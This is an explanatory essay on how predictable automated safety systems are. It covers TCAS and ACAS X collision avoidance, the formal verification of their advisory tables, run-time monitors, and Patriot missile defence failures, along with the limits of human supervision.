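On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* notes that the night was clear, both aircraft had TCAS, and the crews saw each other. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet and talking to the same controller, and there was no other traffic in that part of the upper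 airspace.

The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS advised them to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS advised its crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the advisory, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

The advisories were coordinated correctly, and someone with the software and the flight data could have predicted them. But predicting the collision also required knowing which instruction the Tupolev's crew would obey. In the worked example, the aircraft still pass safely if one pilot does nothing. But if one pilot climbs or descends in the wrong direction at the same rate as the other, the two aircraft stay at the same height as each other, however early the warning comes.

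The crew had two contradictory instructions and about half a minute to act. One instruction came from the controller, whose job was to keep aircraft apart and who didn't know what TCAS had advised. It would therefore be unfair to say the crew simply ignored a machine. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that German investigators found the international rules on responding to advisories ambiguous and strongly criticised Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller.

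The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), as quoted by FlightGlobal, called TCAS a "last line of defence" whose design allows only one procedure after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. A controller giving an instruction at that point doesn't have the information that the two TCAS units have just exchanged.

### Changes to the rules and the software

The BFU made 21 recommendations. According to FlightGlobal, it asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for flying, to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller says, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. It also asked for TCAS to send its advisories to controllers automatically. Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's website, says that ICAO now gives advisories priority over controllers'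 instructions, as American pilots had already learned to do. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew who don't respond to an advisory take responsibility for separation from other aircraft.

These rules make pilots, and therefore the outcome, easier to predict. The designers also changed the software to cope better when pilots do something unexpected. TCAS could already reverse an advisory, but version 7.0 did this poorly when one crew had not complied and, as a result, two aircraft close in height were both climbing or both descending. This happened over Überlingen. Version 7.1 recognises the situation and can reverse the advisory for the crew who are complying.

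Version 7.1 also replaced the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". *TCAS II version 7.1* describes many cases in which pilots responded to the old advisory by climbing or descending faster, when it meant they should climb or descend more slowly. The new advisory often requires a bigger change than necessary, but the designers accepted that because pilots were less likely to do the opposite of what it meant. European rules now require version 7.1.

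Engineers use simulations to look for weaknesses of this kind. In one stress test, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) analysed about 8.4 million simulated encounters between two aircraft, with speeds and accelerations somewhat beyond those typical of American airspace. Even a large simulation can miss a problem if the simulated pilots always follow instructions.

### The Washington collision and the altitude limit

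On 29 January 2025 a regional jet collided with an army helicopter over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that the jet's collision warning system worked properly but didn't advise a manoeuvre because of its built-in altitude limits.

TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground. The FAA's booklet states this limit, so anyone who had read it could have predicted that the crew would get no advice to climb. Predicting this would not have protected the crew, because below the limit safety depended on the people involved and on how the FAA and the army had arranged the helicopter routes.

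The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, wants aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In its simulations, an alert based on these signals could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The head of the pilots' union, quoted in AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026), said the crew had 19 seconds to identify the traffic and the extra time could have saved everyone. That is plausible, but the crew would still have had to find the helicopter at night and avoid it.

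Congress has been slow to agree on requiring ADS-B In. Reuters' *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms* (2026) describes how a Senate bill requiring it by the end of 2031 fell one vote short in the House. A rival House bill, revised in March, would also require airborne collision avoidance systems on airplanes by then. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB* that in September the Board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations inadequate, including the one on ADS-B In. House and Senate negotiators reached a deal on the equipment in November but had not settled the provisions on military aircraft, according to Walsh (2026) in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. Congress still has to pass the final law.

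The rival bill also had provisions on two versions of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. ACAS Xa is for large aircraft, and ACAS Xr is for helicopters.

### The table inside ACAS X

ACAS X's designers wrote a simplified model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assigned penalties to the possible events. A near collision has a very large penalty, and disturbing the pilots with an advisory has a small one. A computer then worked out the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, so people didn't write separate rules for when to climb and when to descend.

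For example, suppose a near collision costs 10,000 points, an advisory costs 10, and the advisory would remove the danger completely. If the chance of a near collision is 1 in 10,000, staying silent has an expected cost of 1 point, so ACAS X gives no advice. If the chance is 1 in 100, staying silent costs 100 points on average and the advisory is worth giving. (These costs are invented.)

To calculate these scores for a whole encounter, the computer starts at the end, where it is clear whether the aircraft have come too close, and works backwards one step at a time. A chess engine works back through its tree in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, whereas the ACAS X calculation averages over the ways the aircraft might move. The scores are stored in a table before any aircraft takes off. In flight, ACAS X looks up the scores for the current situation, taking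 a weighted average of neighbouring entries if the situation falls between them.

ACAS X is deterministic and an engineer can look up any entry in its table, so a single advisory is easy to predict if the readings and recent history are known. But nobody could read the whole table. It has seven dimensions, including relative height, distance and the previous advisory, each with between 25 and 187 values. That makes about 648 billion combinations, which would take more than 20,000 years to read at one per second.

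### Proving when an advisory is safe

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal, Platzer and colleagues found a way to check the table without reading it. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of all positions and speeds from which following the advisory would certainly prevent a near collision. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

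In their model of motion, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed when seen from above. The pilot who receives the advisory may take a few seconds to respond, and then has to accelerate up or down, at or above a set minimum, until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical rate. The other aircraft climbs or descends at a constant rate.

Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more, and suppose the aircraft is level and the pilot responds at once. With the minimum acceleration of a quarter of gravity, the aircraft takes about 3 seconds to reach 25 feet a second. After that, the height it has gained by time *t* is

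25*t* − 39 feet,

where the 39 feet is the height lost because the aircraft needed time to accelerate. The pilot may climb faster than this but not slower, so every permitted path is on or above this one. If the lowest path clears the other aircraft, they all do.

Now suppose the other aircraft is level at the same height, approaching at 900 knots. The climbing aircraft needs more than 100 feet of vertical separation, so 25*t* − 39 must exceed 100, which takes about 5.6 seconds. In that time, the distance between the aircraft shrinks by roughly 8,400 feet. The required horizontal distance is another 500 feet, so the advisory is safe in the model if the other aircraft is more than about 8,900 feet away, whichever of the infinitely many permitted paths the pilot takes.

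Jeannin and colleagues proved general versions of this argument for all the speeds, heights and advisories in their model, and checked the proofs with a program called KeYmaera X. They then extended the model to pilots who respond late and to advisories that ACAS X corrects a few seconds later. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work and presents a method that derives such regions automatically.

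If the current situation is inside the safe region for "climb", the proof shows that climbing as advised will keep the aircraft apart, as long as the model's assumptions hold. A pilot who knows this still doesn't know whether ACAS X will advise a climb, a descent or nothing.

### Comparing the proof with the real table

Formulas for the safe regions let Jeannin and colleagues test the table's entries with simple arithmetic instead of simulating every future flight path. They tested all 648 billion combinations in a development version of ACAS X. The check took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each.

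They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the test and a different advisory would have passed it. They repeated the comparison with 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which is why the results are ranges:

| Test | Counterexamples | States where no advisory passed |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory must be safe even if ACAS X never changes it | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
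| ACAS X may correct the advisory later | 32 to 899 million | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

The strict test in the first row covered only the roughly 196 billion states in which no advisory was already in force. Some of its billions of counterexamples arise by design, because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger remains, to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily. When the researchers tried a large number of the counterexamples on the full system, later advisories resolved many of them, but not all.

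The counterexamples in the second row are more worrying because a later advisory might not be able to correct them. They make up between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 700 of the states. Some of these states may hardly ever occur, so these fractions are not the chance of bad advice on a real flight, or of a collision. The regions are also conservative, so an advisory can fail the test and still be safe.

One counterexample to the strict test shows how advice can create a danger. An aircraft is climbing at 33 feet a second. Another is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 25 feet a second. They are closing horizontally at 200 feet a second, so they will pass in 20 seconds. If nothing changes, the first aircraft will climb 660 feet in that time and the other will descend 500, leaving them 560 feet apart as they pass.

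But the table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot levels off immediately, the aircraft climbs only about 68 more feet. The other aircraft will then be 100 feet above the starting height, so they will pass about 32 feet apart, unless ACAS X changes its advice in time.

The ACAS X team had independently found the same fault through simulation and was already correcting it for a later version. Jeannin and colleagues also turned counterexamples into test encounters and gave them to the designers. The agreement between two separate methods is good evidence that the fault was real, but the correction can't be credited to the proof alone.

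Rice's theorem doesn't prevent any of this, because it rules out a checker that works for all programs, and Jeannin and colleagues only had to check one table.

### What the proof leaves out

The comparison assumed exact measurements of both aircraft's position and speed, which no real sensor can guarantee. It also tested only the entries stored in the table. When a real situation falls between entries, ACAS X blends their scores, and the blend could give the best score to an advisory that does not score best in any of the neighbouring entries. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification of it.

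The straight-line model excludes turns and keeps the other aircraft's rate of climb constant, even though that aircraft may have its own collision avoidance system. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes some of these restrictions by treating the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently. The proof then has to hold for anything the other pilot does within the rules of the game.

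Adding a third aircraft makes checking every state impractical. If engineers used the same spacing, its distance, speed, direction, height and rate of climb would multiply the number of states by about 786 million, so a comparison that took eight days would take about 17 million years on the same computers. Designers avoid building a table that large by scoring each nearby aircraft separately and combining the scores, but the combined advice also needs checking.

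Faults can also occur where proved software connects to other parts of a system. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that spread work over several computers and that their developers had proved correct. It found 16 faults. Most were in the unproved code that connected the proved part to the network or the disk, and others were in the specifications or the proof tools. None were in the proved protocols, which suggests that the proofs worked but didn't cover enough. Amazon's engineers had a related problem when their code gradually departed from a sound design.

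ACAS X could have similar gaps in its sensors, the blending of scores or the program that reads the table. Engineers still have to test the complete aircraft system even when the mathematics is right.

### Smaller tables and new checks in 2026

When engineers rewrite a formula to make it faster or easier to test, someone has to show that the old proof still applies. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) presents a way to prove that such changes are sound, and uses it to transfer the ACAS X safety theorem from one description of the safe region to another.

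ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns. Its horizontal advice comes from five tables of nearly 90 million states each, one for each possible previous advisory. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 by converting it to a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart of yes/no questions that stores identical branches only once. The smaller version gives the same advice for every state in the table, but it omits the scores that ACAS Xu needs when several aircraft are nearby.

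The compressed form also lets a computer check a property across a whole table at once. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed and verified on some of the neural networks built to imitate the tables. Four were false in at least one of the original tables, and the checker found specific states that violated them.

The tables may still be safe. A property is only somebody's description of good advice, and there may be a good reason for the optimised tables to depart from it. But somebody has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong. The result also shows that facts proved about an imitation may not be true of the original.

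The networks can be poor imitations of the tables when a manoeuvre is needed. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the 45 networks in a widely used set. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the states that needed no manoeuvre, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those that did. The average score can still be high because a large part of the table advises no manoeuvre.

### Handing control to a simpler program

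If engineers can't prove that a complex program is safe, they can put a run-time monitor beside it. The monitor checks a limit on every update and hands control to a simple program if the complex one is about to cross that limit. Engineers then have to prove only that the simple program is safe and that the monitor will switch early enough, even if the complex program remains unpredictable.

For example, a drone might be flying towards a wall at 20 metres a second. Its complex program can steer around obstacles, its simple program can only brake, at 4 metres per second squared, and a monitor decides when to switch from the first to the second. Braking to a stop takes 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres. The monitor must also allow 2 metres for the distance the drone may fly between checks, if it checks ten times a second, and 3 metres if the drone's measured position could be wrong by that much. It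 must therefore switch to the simple program 55 metres from the wall, even if the complex program was about to turn safely at 30 metres.

The monitor limits the drone's performance. To work within 20 metres of the wall without triggering the monitor, the drone would have to slow to about 11 metres a second. Better brakes or sensors would reduce this loss, as would a more capable backup program, though that program would be harder to verify.

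The ACAS X comparison gives some idea of how disruptive a monitor would be in aviation. If the monitor replaced the table's advice whenever that advice failed the strict test and a proved alternative existed, it would intervene in about 15 billion states. Many of those interventions would disturb pilots unnecessarily, because ACAS X would have resolved the encounter itself a few seconds later. If the monitor allowed for later corrections, it would intervene in fewer than a billion states. Either way, in more than 10 billion states it would have no proved advisory to switch to, so it would have to act before the aircraft reached those states.

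In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues avoid the late switch with a controller that selects only sequences of actions it can prove will remain safe under the model's assumptions. The controller can change its priorities during operation, but it has to reject any action it can't prove safe, however useful.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe a method that mainly requires extra memory instead of reducing performance. They note that even a heavily reduced horizontal table for ACAS Xu would need at least 4 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes. They trained neural networks to imitate simplified collision avoidance tables, then stored the correct answer for every entry a network got wrong. The program checks the stored list first and uses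 the network only if the situation isn't there.

The best network designs reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries in the original table. Together with the stored corrections, the networks were almost a thousand times smaller than the original for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. The combined system matches the original at every grid point but isn't guaranteed to match it between points. It would also reproduce any mistake in the original table.

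A monitor is much more restrictive if engineers can verify only a small part of what a network does. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* describes a very small network whose only inputs were relative height, relative vertical speed and the time before the aircraft would be in horizontal conflict. The researchers divided the possible situations into 23.2 million cells, of which about 185,000 were critical. They could prove the network safe in only 21,400 of the critical cells. A monitor that let the network act only where it was proven safe would therefore take over in about 88 per cent of the critical cells, including any where the network would have avoided the collision by itself.

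## The Patriot air defence system and its human supervisors

Patriot, the US Army's mobile air defence system, can launch missiles by itself, whereas collision avoidance systems only advise pilots. In one of its modes, Patriot fires unless a person stops it. The Army first deployed it in 1984 to shoot down aircraft, and later adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles, which fly much faster. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at an Iraqi missile that then killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot missiles shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen.

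### How Patriot classifies a track and fires

A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control station for the crew. Each reflected radar pulse shows where an object is, and the computer uses a series of these positions to work out the object's track, meaning its speed, altitude and direction. It then compares the track with written descriptions of different threats. *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the factors the computer uses.

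The battery also sends out a coded signal, and equipment on friendly aircraft should automatically send back a reply that identifies them as friendly. Engineers call this "identification friend or foe", or IFF. A missing reply doesn't show that an aircraft is hostile, because its equipment may be broken or set to the wrong code, but Patriot's rules counted it as one sign of a hostile missile.

Suppose a rule classifies a track as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, if it is faster than 200 metres a second, descending, heading for the battery and not answering the IFF signal. (These limits are invented.) A fighter descending towards an airfield behind the battery meets the first three conditions, so its classification depends entirely on its IFF equipment. Anyone who knows the limits can predict how the computer will classify a given track but, as with the landmine,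 they don't know what will come along.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, explains the two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so it will fire if the operator does nothing because they are confused or looking elsewhere. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

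The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where far more aircraft could be mistaken for missiles. Hawley and his colleagues found the mode's rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, because they worked badly in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but this changed in 1991, when Patriot faced ballistic missiles too fast for people to engage step by step.

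### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where it will be next and searches only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends (0.000110011…), just as a third never ends in decimals, but the computer had only 24 bits to store it.

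GAO's figures match a value of one tenth cut off after 23 binary places. One tenth of 2²³ is 838,860.8, so dropping the 0.8 makes the stored value too small by 0.8/2²³, or about 0.000000095. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error grows to 0.343 seconds.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
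| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last figure about 575 metres. At either speed, the battery's radar would have searched the wrong place.

The clock error alone doesn't quite explain the failure. To predict a missile's next position, the computer needs only the time between two moments. If both clock readings are slow by nearly the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not to others. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled. Knight Capital's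 update was also incomplete, reaching only seven of its eight servers.

The error depended only on the software and how many hours a battery had been running, so an engineer could have calculated it by hand before the war. The designers had no strong reason to do this, because they expected Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

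The Army did learn about the problem in time:

| Date (February 1991) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Patriot project office receives Israeli data showing that the range gate has shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours |
| 16 | The Army releases corrected software |
| 21 | The office warns users about "very long run times" but doesn't say how long that is |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
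| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

Project officials told GAO that Patriot loses a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50 per cent. The gate shifted by 20 per cent in 8 hours, or 2.5 per cent an hour, so Patriot would lose a Scud after running for about 20 hours. The Army had the data to calculate this two weeks before the attack but didn't, because officials assumed that nobody was running a battery for that long.

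The Israeli data came from recorders attached to the batteries. American commanders had similar recorders but didn't use them, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

Restarting the battery took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A restart every eight hours would have taken less than five minutes a day and kept the shift at or below 20 per cent. The crew could have followed an instruction to do this without knowing anything about binary fractions. Restarting would have let the battery track the Scud and fire, but the interceptor might still have missed, and experts dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped in that war.

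### The three incidents of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

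The identification check should have prevented the mistake. The battery sent an encrypted signal (Mode 4), but the Tornado didn't reply, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery couldn't use Mode 1, a simpler code that all coalition aircraft shared, because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though the Tornado's equipment might not have answered in either mode if it had no power.

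The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to The Cove, the whole sequence from classification to impact took three minutes.

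The American investigation found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure. The British inquiry agreed about the failure but also listed the criteria, the crew's training, the rules of engagement and the aircraft's route planning as contributory factors.

About two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. The F-16 pilot made much the same mistake as the Tornado's attackers, but was misled by a radar lock-on rather than a symbol on a screen.

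The third incident, on 2 April, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. It followed from a precaution the Army had taken after the loss of the Tornado. In Hawley's account, it happened like this:

1. Commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before any launch. The batteries' computers stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.
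2. Electromagnetic interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
3. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare.
4. Because the computers were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.
5. Near the predicted meeting point, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker. It found no ballistic missile there, but it did find the F/A-18.

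Anyone who had the automatic setting in mind could have predicted step 4 with certainty. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know about the setting or forgot it under pressure. Because of the standby order, a routine preparation had become the decision to fire, much as the household rules in the vacuum cleaner example meant that cleaning the hall led to unlocking the front door.

*Machine Failing* explains that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and produce false missile tracks. Crews had seen such tracks before. A reporter whose account appears in the AI Incident Database remembered a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, running into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" while officers stared at their screens.

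The official findings on the F/A-18 are less clear. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial rewrite of an NBC story, says investigators found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, which is hard to reconcile with Hawley's account. In *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, Ricks (2004) quotes a military spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the officer, unlike the board, didn't know what the missile was about to hit.

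### Why a rare mistake produced a common false alarm

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, counted 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the 30-day campaign and only nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, a large share of the alarms from even a very accurate classification rule will be false.

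Suppose the rule classifies every missile correctly and misclassifies only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it gives about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms are false. If it misclassifies one flight in 1,000, then 41 of its 50 alarms are false.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, so the risk to a pilot was about one in 20,000 per flight. But the system had only 11 engagements, so nearly one in five of them brought down a friendly aircraft. A crew about to fire needs to know this second rate, but the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

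The Board still judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no Iraqi ballistic missile killed any coalition troops. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that Patriot units did not engage another six missiles because of where they were going to land. Predicting where they would land was useful outcome-level prediction, and it relied on the same kind of tracking that had failed at Dhahran.

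The Board also found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly". The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### Testing the conditions for supervision

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The ICRC's 2019 report gives three conditions for such supervision: the person must be aware of the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a way to do so. The table applies these conditions to the four incidents.

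| Incident | Awareness | Time | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | The crew didn't know that long running times had moved the range gate so far | Two weeks after the Israeli data arrived | A restart of 60 to 90 seconds |
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew saw a missile symbol and had poor contact with headquarters | About a minute | They could hold their fire |
| F-16, 2003 | The pilot thought the battery was an enemy one | The published accounts don't give a figure | The pilot could hold fire |
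| F/A-18, 2003 | The officer saw a false missile and seems to have overlooked the automatic setting | Very little, if the missile had been real | Leaving the launchers on standby, or aborting the missile in flight |

The F-16 case doesn't fit this pattern well, because its pilot wasn't supervising the battery. In the other three cases, the supervisors could have prevented the deaths but didn't know they needed to act. Wiener's comparison with ataxia, in which healthy muscles are useless without a sense of where the limbs are, describes their situation well.

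Supervisors also need time to understand a situation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed only a moment to hold their fire, but they would have had to contact someone with a wider view of the airspace to find out that the track was a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The inquiry thought this wider view would probably have helped them identify the Tornado. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness across the whole air defence system. Different radars often couldn't share or match their tracks, and the board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone".

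The ICRC describes supervision with the power to intervene as an absolute minimum, and warns that it is "not a panacea" even when a system meets all three conditions. One reason it gives is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Another is the "moral buffer", the distance people can feel from a decision when a machine has a part in it.

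### What Hawley found about crews

After the 2003 incidents, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory asked Hawley to help find out.

Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted Patriot naively and hadn't prepared its crews to supervise it. After 1991 the Army had cut the crews' training and let their experience level fall. Crews spent much of their training on set drills, which qualified them to join a unit's rota but didn't teach them to handle situations the drills didn't cover. The crew that shot down the Tornado had completed all their training, according to the Ministry of Defence. It had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not how to recognise a false alarm.

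Hawley argues that an automated system with an undertrained crew is in effect fully automatic. An operator who doesn't understand how the computer reached its classification has no basis for rejecting it. Practice on routine cases doesn't solve this, because the operator is there for the unusual ones. Long periods without trouble also make people less watchful. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automatic system, even with good training, and says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for such a job.

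Hawley had warned the Army about this in a working paper in 1992. Twelve years later, a specialist on the investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the second war. The laboratory published a version only in 2005, after the incidents, so outsiders can't easily judge how specific the original was. But he claims only that his field can predict the kinds of mistake people will make with an automated system, not when or how often they will make them. That falls short of predicting individual actions, but it is enough to design training around.

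By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching crews to question its classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when something unexpected happened. Hawley's account is largely personal, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust.

*Machine Failing* agrees with Hawley about Patriot's design but is more doubtful that better crews could have helped. It argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. It places the main fault in a development process that brought in soldiers only at the end, when changes were expensive. Hawley remembers an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army deployed it anyway. *Machine Failing* also cites a finding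 that tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or told the crews about it in training.

These views are largely compatible. Better training wouldn't have repaired the Tornado's transponder, but a crew that knew the test results might have used their minute differently.

### The case for automatic fire

A Scud covers 100 kilometres in about a minute. Suppose a battery detects one at that distance and has to fire before it comes within 50 kilometres. The crew has 30 seconds, which may be enough to check a single track. If six missiles arrive together, they have five seconds for each, and an operator who needs ten seconds per missile will deal with three of them and miss the rest. (The detection and firing distances are invented.)

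Hawley accepts this argument despite his criticisms. He says that near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a large ballistic missile attack, and that a crew who trust the system too little can also cause a disaster. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order effectively put Patriot out of action. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out how much damage the order would have allowed.

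Supporters of automatic modes also argue that people can make them predictable by limiting where and how they work. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on an earlier expert meeting, describes C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. The commander decides when to switch it on and can switch it off at any time. The system receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and fires only within zones calculated from them. A speaker at the meeting said that nobody had reported any harm to civilians in 11 years of use.

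That is a good record, though it depends on what people reported. When participants asked whether anyone could intervene at such speeds, a speaker replied that C-RAM ran only for limited periods. Running it for short periods leaves fewer chances for a mistake, but doesn't give the operator more time to intervene once one has begun. Another speaker said that Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, intercepted almost 90 per cent of its targets but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft.

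Limits of this kind would probably have prevented two of the Patriot disasters. Restarting the battery at least every eight hours would have kept the range gate on the Scud at Dhahran. In 2003, narrower criteria based on Iraq's own missiles might well have saved the Tornado, as might a return route that avoided the battery. But with narrow criteria, a battery may fail to identify a missile that nobody expected Iraq to have.

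This approach would have been less likely to save the F/A-18, because the batteries' automatic mode was already limited to ballistic missiles and the false track looked like one. Engineers would have needed to keep the radars further apart or require a second sensor to confirm the track.

*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 policy paper by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that the military set such limits before it buys a weapon, with certification before the contract is awarded. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. Patriot's history supports this only in part. The Army corrected the clock within five days of receiving the Israeli data, and commanders changed the launch procedure during the 2003 war. But the corrected software arrived a day late, and the new procedure helped to cause the next death.

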